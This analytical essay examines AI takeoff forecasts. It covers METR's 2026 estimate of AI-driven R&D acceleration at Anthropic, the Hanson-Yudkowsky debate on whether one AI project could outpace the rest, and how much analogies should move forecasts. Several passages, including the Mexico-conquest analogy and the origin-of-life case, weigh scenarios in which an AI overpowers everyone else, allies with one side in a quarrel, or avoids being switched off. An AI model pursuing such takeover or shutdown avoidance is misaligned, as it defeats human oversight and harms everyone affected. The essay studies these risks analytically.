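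Anthropic had earlier looked for a sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress and reported that it had not found one. Its estimates rose in the autumn. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 when it later released Haiku 5.5.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data, concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The factor was 1.9 on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their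 very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, the pace would have risen by a factor of about 1.2 without AI.

METR had access to unreleased models' results, which is why its figure is higher than Anthropic's last one. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the tests give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Part of Anthropic's gain may therefore be catching up with those companies. The index also favours tasks with clear answers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

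In informal polls that METR cites, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That happens to be about the factor that the threshold set by Cunningham and colleagues would require over a rise of 16 index points. Anthropic hasn't necessarily crossed the threshold, because the new model presumably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and would need a larger gain. METR also considered the polls very weak evidence.

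AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models were a new technique, not a sign that AI had begun to speed up its own development. They don't account for METR's result, though, because they first appeared in 2024, within METR's comparison period.

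The doubled pace does not measure *r*, because *r* describes what happens when only the software changes, and Anthropic was adding computing power throughout. A company could double its pace once by giving its staff good AI assistants, then slow down again as the easier improvements ran out. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

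### Would one project keep its gains?

Even a large acceleration would not by itself put one AI ahead of all the others. That was the main subject of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson's case goes roughly like this:

1. Better AI will come from a great many modest improvements, and no single project will find most of them.
2. Improvements leak, because people change jobs, publish papers and copy products, and their owners can often earn more by selling them than by hiding them.
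3. So every project will get most of its improvements from elsewhere.
4. So AI projects will advance more or less together, even if they all advance very fast.

One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in California built computer tools in the 1960s and deliberately used them to build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared on-screen editing. His group was about as close to a self-improving project as anyone had come, but it didn't get far ahead of everyone else. Some of his staff moved to Xerox, and other companies made fortunes from the group's ideas.

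Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse makes its user slightly more efficient but no more intelligent, so each tool did little to speed up work on the next. An AI that improved its own thinking would also become better at making further improvements. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. If each generation of neutrons is slightly smaller than the last, the reaction dies away. When each generation was 1.0006 times as large as the last, the reaction doubled about every two minutes. Yudkowsky also doubted that AI projects would trade much, because a component from one design might not work in another, and a project that was improving very quickly would gain little from slower ones.

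The record so far supports Hanson. On the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each held first place at some point between March 2024 and March 2025. In March 2026 the ratings were 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI (Stanford HAI, 2026). The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 per cent of the time.

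Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed ones. Stanford HAI puts the best closed model's lead over the best open one at 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. That lead is roughly 50 points on a rating of about 1,500, which means people would prefer the closed model about 57 per cent of the time. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Important techniques have also spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable one and explained its methods.

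But these tests are less decisive than they look, because Arena ratings reflect which answers people like, and a model could be much better at AI research without being much more pleasant to talk to. The tests also cover only released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic said it removed evidence from METR's report to avoid helping other developers, so it evidently thinks some of its improvements have not leaked yet and would help competitors if they did.

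Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens once AI does most of the research, and no developer has reached that point. Before then, both men would expect several projects to stay close together.

The simple model shows why a small gap might start to matter. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months behind. At *r* = 2, the leader's software is 1.2 times as good as the rival's after 12 months, 1.5 times after 26 months and 3.3 times after 37. At *r* = 0.5, the ratio instead falls from 1.14 after one year to 1.03 after seven. Hanson's leaks would shrink the gap. If copying cut the delay to one month, the leader's software at *r* = 2 would be only 1.6 times as good as the rival's after 37 months.

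The two men's disagreement depends partly on whether copying speeds up as much as research does. People who change jobs or read papers spread ideas at a human pace, which may be too slow once software doubles every few weeks. But AI could also make copying faster, for example by working out how a rival's product was made. In this model, a rival with 3.3 times as many chips could do as much research as the leader even after 37 months, so better software alone would not give the leader a decisive advantage.

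## How far an analogy should move a forecast

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what kind of reasoning could settle their argument. Hanson compared AI to earlier jumps in the growth of the world economy. Yudkowsky thought nothing in history resembled a self-improving AI closely enough for that, and that we should work out causes instead. Hanson replied in his post *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, from 19 November 2008, that there were many more ways to reason than these two.

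Hanson used "abstraction" to mean ignoring some details of a thing in order to emphasise others. To work out how hard a hammer hits, you need its length and the weight of its head, but not its colour. To decide whether it would look good on a wall, you need its colour and texture. A hammer and a mask of similar colours are alike for the decorator but not for the carpenter, so it is pointless to ask whether they are alike in general. Hanson thought an analogy was bad when it relied on features that had little bearing on the question. He argued that research on economic growth had identified the right features for AI, and that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were all similar in those respects.

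Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that such groupings are never neutral. He argued that anyone who uses the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI has already made most of the argument. He described two ways to predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. The first is to note that other people who drank it died. The second, which he wanted for AI, is to use the knowledge that coniine, a chemical in hemlock, disrupts the junctions between nerves and muscles. This method would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

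One reader complained that Yudkowsky had made one side sound like a five-year-old and the other like a college graduate. Another asked how much he thought he knew about the underlying mechanics. The second objection is more serious, because knowledge of causes is a better guide than a list of past cases only if that knowledge is right. Nobody in 2008 understood self-improving AI as well as biochemists understand coniine. Yudkowsky's main concept, the "optimization process", was also very broad, covering both natural selection and human engineers.

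### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described the disagreement using two ideas from other fields. An inside view is a forecast built from the details of a project, and an outside view is a forecast based only on how similar projects turned out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team designing a school course, whose members expected to need 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced colleague about similar teams, and the colleague said that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

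Hanson applied the outside view to the whole history of growth. He counted about four occasions when growth suddenly became much faster: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he estimated that another jump might well come within a century, and that the new economy would double every week to every month.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a pattern observed under one policy may disappear when the policy changes, an argument now called the Lucas critique. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But when the American central bank tried to use this pattern by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should model what people want and what limits them, because these are more likely to stay the same when policy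 changes.

Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He had asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why a chart of future computing power kept the same trend even after a $1,000 computer became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky argued that engineers who ran on the chips they designed should design the next chips faster. On the simplest calculation, each doubling takes half as long as the last, first 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, so the total never exceeds 36 months. He didn't believe these figures, which ignore the time it takes to build a factory, but he found it even harder to believe that much faster engineers would make no difference.

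Yudkowsky complained that everyone who took the outside view chose a different reference class, the set of past cases that supplies the base rate. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and Hanson chose farming and industry. An online commenter chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", with a success rate of zero. The outside view has done well in experiments on tasks such as Christmas shopping, where this year closely resembles last year. Yudkowsky took the disagreement about reference classes as a sign that AI is too different from past cases for the method to work.

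Hanson and Yudkowsky would therefore accept different evidence. Hanson wanted concepts that had already proved useful on things we can check, and distrusted new ones invented for a distant subject. Yudkowsky wanted a causal model that fits many past records at once, and would reject any that got the past wrong. For example, he thought a model in which the number of minds matters most would wrongly imply that ten chimpanzees could replace a human researcher.

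Each standard has a weakness. Hanson's could make us miss a new cause until it had already taken effect. Yudkowsky's is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because many different models can fit the same few facts, and he admitted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. We can partly combine the two by starting from a base rate and adjusting it for a causal argument only as far as the evidence for the cause justifies.

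### Two tests from philosophy

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Mary Hesse argued that an analogy deserves weight only if the features the two cases share help cause, in the source case, the feature being predicted in the other. There must also be no known difference between the cases in anything essential to that cause.

Charles Darwin's comparison between farm breeding and natural selection, an example in Holyoak's *Analogy* (2004), passes both tests. Breeders change their animals by choosing which ones reproduce, and this works because offspring inherit their parents' traits. Wild animals inherit traits too. Nobody chooses which wild animals breed, but this difference doesn't spoil the argument, because hunger, disease and predators also leave some animals with more offspring than others.

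In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Paul Bartha made similar demands. The person arguing has to state the connection in the source case explicitly, and there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. Bartha thought an analogy that meets these conditions makes its conclusion plausible, meaning it deserves serious investigation, but that doesn't make the conclusion probable.

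People seem to apply something like the first test without training. According to Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, they prefer comparisons whose shared features are connected by causal or similar relations to comparisons that only list separate features. This preference is sensible, but it also makes a neat causal story, such as White's theory that stirrups produced feudalism, persuasive before anyone has checked it.

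The third premise of the Roman argument was that a new AI would be in roughly the same position as the hundred scientists, with a great deal of insight and no industry of its own. The scientists would fail because nobody in the empire could make a modern cartridge, not because they had no industry of their own. Slater had none either, but his neighbours in Pawtucket could make what he needed. An AI today could order a cartridge, or almost anything else that existing factories produce. Because of this difference, we can't infer from the scientists' failure that an AI would fail. The analogy does support a narrower claim, that an AI would have to wait whenever its plan needed a tool that nobody has built yet.

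The second premise of the argument from Mexico was that the Spaniards had advantages that made up for their tiny numbers. If this means steel and horses, it does badly on the first test, because expeditions with the same equipment failed in Florida and Chile. It does better if the advantage was being a useful ally to people who already wanted to overthrow the Aztecs. That clearly helped cause the victory, and an AI could also offer its help to one side in a quarrel. The two important differences are that people could switch the AI off and that the other side could use an AI of its own. Either might stop the AI, but neither is certain to, so the conclusion is plausible in Bartha's sense. To say how probable it is, we would need to know how often people would notice in time and how good the rival AIs would be.

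### Putting a number on it

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if takeoff is fast) / P(evidence if takeoff is slow)

Suppose you give a fast takeoff a 20 per cent chance, so the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. You then find evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if takeoff will be fast as if it will be slow. The odds rise to 0.375, and the probability rises to 0.375/1.375, or about 27 per cent. Evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if takeoff will be slow would instead lower the probability from 20 to about 14 per cent.

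For a historical case, even a ratio of 1.5 may be generous. The events happened long ago and would have been the same however AI turns out, so they can affect the forecast only by changing our view of some general claim. Suppose the claim is that progress in a field usually speeds up a lot once its products start helping with its own research. You think this is 50 per cent likely. If it is true, you give a fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance, and if it is false, 10 per cent, which averages to 20. Now someone shows you a good historical example, and you raise the claim to 60 per cent. The new forecast is:

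0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%

Even if the example convinced you completely, you would only get to 30 per cent, because other things could still prevent a fast takeoff.

An analogy should also move a forecast less if it comes from an advocate who went looking for it. History is long enough that someone who wants a story about sudden success can nearly always find one. If he had a 95 per cent chance of finding one in a world heading for a fast takeoff and a 90 per cent chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, which raises a forecast of 20 per cent to 21. If he was certain to find one either way, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 20 per cent.

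Several stories can also look like more evidence than they are. Three independent cases, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a forecast from 20 per cent to 46 per cent. But if all three depend on the same cause, the second and third add little. For instance, Pizarro's capture of Atahualpa is not fully independent of Cortés's success, because Pizarro could copy him.

Opposing stories are also suspect because, as Yudkowsky points out, strong evidence should almost never turn up on both sides of the same question. He lists many records that seem relevant to AI but seem to disagree. Chess programs gained strength at a steady rate as their computing power multiplied, but human evolution did not need ten times as long for each new step in brainpower. He argues that both records can be true because they describe different things, so we shouldn't pick one or count how many support each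 side. Likewise, the stories about Rome and Mexico can both be convincing because they describe different things.

### Do analogies improve forecasts?

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether experts predict better when they use analogies systematically. They worried that people stop looking once they find a case that supports what they already think. They gave the example of American officials who approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing it only with Milford Haven in Wales, which had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground at Milford Haven and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

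The experiment used eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Green and Armstrong disguised the ones that had already happened and gave experts between three and six possible outcomes for each. Some experts simply chose an outcome. Others described as many similar cases as they could, listed similarities and differences, scored each case out of ten for similarity, and said which outcome it matched. A fixed rule then took the outcome of the highest-scoring case as the forecast. A 2004 version of Green and Armstrong's paper gives the details:

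| Method | Correct forecasts (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28 |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32 |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46 |
| Only one analogy | 38 |
| Two or more analogies | 56 |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest one | 60 |

The experts' own judgement made their forecasts worse. After listing their analogies, they made forecasts, 42 per cent of which were correct. In 22 cases they contradicted their own analogies, and they were right in only a quarter of these, while the rule was right in 45 per cent. Neither long experience as a conflict specialist nor discussing the problem with colleagues helped. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a companion study in which 28 per cent of experts' high-confidence forecasts were correct, compared with 41 per cent of their low-confidence ones.

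These results support asking for several cases, but they are less solid than they look in the table. The study covered only eight conflicts, and the gain varied enormously between them. Structured analogies scored 92 per cent on the dam and 8 per cent on the takeover, and did worse than unaided judgement on the nurses' dispute. The 60 per cent figure comes from 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the methods at random, and people who can think of two similar disputes may know more about disputes. This might explain why experts with more analogies did better, even though rules that combined all of an expert's analogies did worse than the rule that used only the closest.

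The more important limit for our purposes is that these were familiar kinds of events. Many experts had been through a strike or a merger, but nobody has been through an AI takeoff. We can still list several cases and their differences before forecasting, but we have no reason to expect 60 per cent accuracy from doing so.

In 2020 AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, published another alternative to relying on a single story, a survey of 37 technological trends that looked for sudden jumps. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. For example, if a record had been doubling every fifty years and a new machine multiplied it by eight, that would be three doublings at once, or a jump of 150 years.

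The survey found ten events that produced a clear jump, equal to more than a century of progress, in at least one measure, and dozens that were smaller or less certain. The ten included nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives; the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it; and a material that carried electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures.

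Large jumps therefore happen, but not often. They are probably even rarer than they are in the survey, because the researchers chose many of the trends after someone suggested they contained a jump. Some jumps also mattered little. The *Great Eastern*, for example, lost money as a passenger ship. Takeoff could also be fast without any jump. If an AI's ability doubled every month, it would rise about 4,000-fold in a year without leaving its trend. The survey is most useful for choosing a forecaster's starting number, because it includes trends in which nothing dramatic happened.

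### Who predicted better, Hanson or Yudkowsky?

We can also judge a way of reasoning by the predictions it produced. In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn reviewed the debate in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, considering for each prediction whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by what happened in the fifteen years after the debate.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
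|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first? | AI | Probably uploads | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI help others? | Mostly no | Yes | Hanson |
| Does AI depend more on clever algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms | Much more on computing power than Yudkowsky thought | Hanson |
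| Does AI need the knowledge that humans have built up? | Mostly no | Yes | Unclear |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson did a little better overall, and gave much of the credit to his method. Hanson had used ordinary economics to predict that AI designs would converge and that projects would benefit from each other's work. Yudkowsky had relied partly on his reading of human evolution when he played down the importance of computing power. He guessed that a mind about as clever as a human could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996.

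Readers disputed several of these verdicts in the comments under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. 1a3orn had pointed out that two image-generating models can be combined by averaging the numbers inside them. One reader replied that this works only if the models share a starting point, which most large language models don't. Another would have given the prediction about combining models to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch, and the one about human knowledge to Hanson, because the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating people.

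A third reader thought 1a3orn had been too kind to Hanson. The reader argued that if Hanson admired Cyc because he believed intelligence needs a lot of hand-built knowledge, he should have expected today's method of having one general design learn from data to fail.

One reader objected with a time-travel story. Suppose you could send people in 2008 either a batch of modern chips or the research papers that explain modern AI. The reader thought the papers would get them further, so algorithms mattered more than 1a3orn allowed. But this is another guess about something that never happened. People in 2008 would still have needed a lot of computing power to use the papers. They could have bought or built it by then, so the story mostly shows that the effects of algorithms and computing power are hard to separate.

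The scores also count some predictions twice. Hanson gets separate credit for predicting shared knowledge and shared improvements, but both followed from his expectation that designs would become more alike. If we treat them as one success, the two men are roughly level. Hanson also favoured well-tested concepts but still made two clear mistakes, on Cyc and uploads, so the record isn't strong evidence for his method. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that machine learning's lead over uploading had probably made Hanson's position less relevant, and that Christiano had become the main defender of gradual takeoff.

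Events since 2023 have not settled the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Developers have spent far more on computing power, which favours Hanson, although algorithms have kept improving quickly too. DeepSeek caught up quickly with OpenAI's first reasoning model, as Hanson would expect. But DeepSeek also described a version of its model that learned to reason by trial and error, without first being trained on worked solutions. This supports Yudkowsky's view that AI can do without much human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go in 2017 without using any human games, is stronger evidence for that view, because DeepSeek started from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

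None of these predictions was about the main question of whether one AI would suddenly leave the others behind. Someone who thinks Hanson's predictions were slightly better should trust his arguments slightly more, but shouldn't treat that question as answered.

### Judging a new comparison

The tests above give a short procedure for the next comparison that someone proposes:

1. Decide which claim the case is about: how fast AI improves, how fast it changes technology, or whether one AI could overpower everyone else.
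2. Work out what caused the result in the source case, and ignore features that were merely present.
3. Check that AI would share the cause, and look for known differences that would stop it working.
4. Ask how the advocate found the case, and look for similar cases that ended differently.
5. Estimate how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true, and count cases with the same cause only once.

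Yudkowsky discussed the origin of life in the 2008 debate with Hanson. For billions of years, the universe contained nothing that built on its own successes. Then a molecule, or perhaps a group of them, began to make copies of itself. Some copies contained errors, and a few of those copied themselves better. Everything alive descends from that beginning. Yudkowsky used the case only to suggest how large an event self-improving AI might be, and said he was not extrapolating from it. But someone could easily use it to argue that because one small self-improving system once took over the world, an AI could too.

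The evolution of animals from single cells is an analogy for AI overpowering everyone else. It can't support a forecast of fast takeoff, because that evolution took about three billion years.

The first self-replicating molecule spread partly because it copied itself with occasional useful errors, and an AI that designs its successors would have something similar. But the molecule also spread because it had no opponents. Yudkowsky wrote that nothing else in the universe "was even trying", and that there was nobody outside to trade improvements with. A new AI would lack this second advantage, because it would meet billions of people and a number of rival AIs, many of them trying to stop it or copy it.

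The case is also subject to selection bias, because only a planet where life succeeded could produce anyone to study it. If a million other molecules began to copy themselves and then died out, we would have no record of them.

The origin of life shows that something tiny can come to matter more than everything around it if it improves and the rest doesn't. People on both sides already accept this, so a likelihood ratio of 1.05 seems generous. It would raise a 20 per cent estimate of the chance that one AI overpowers everyone else to about 21 per cent.
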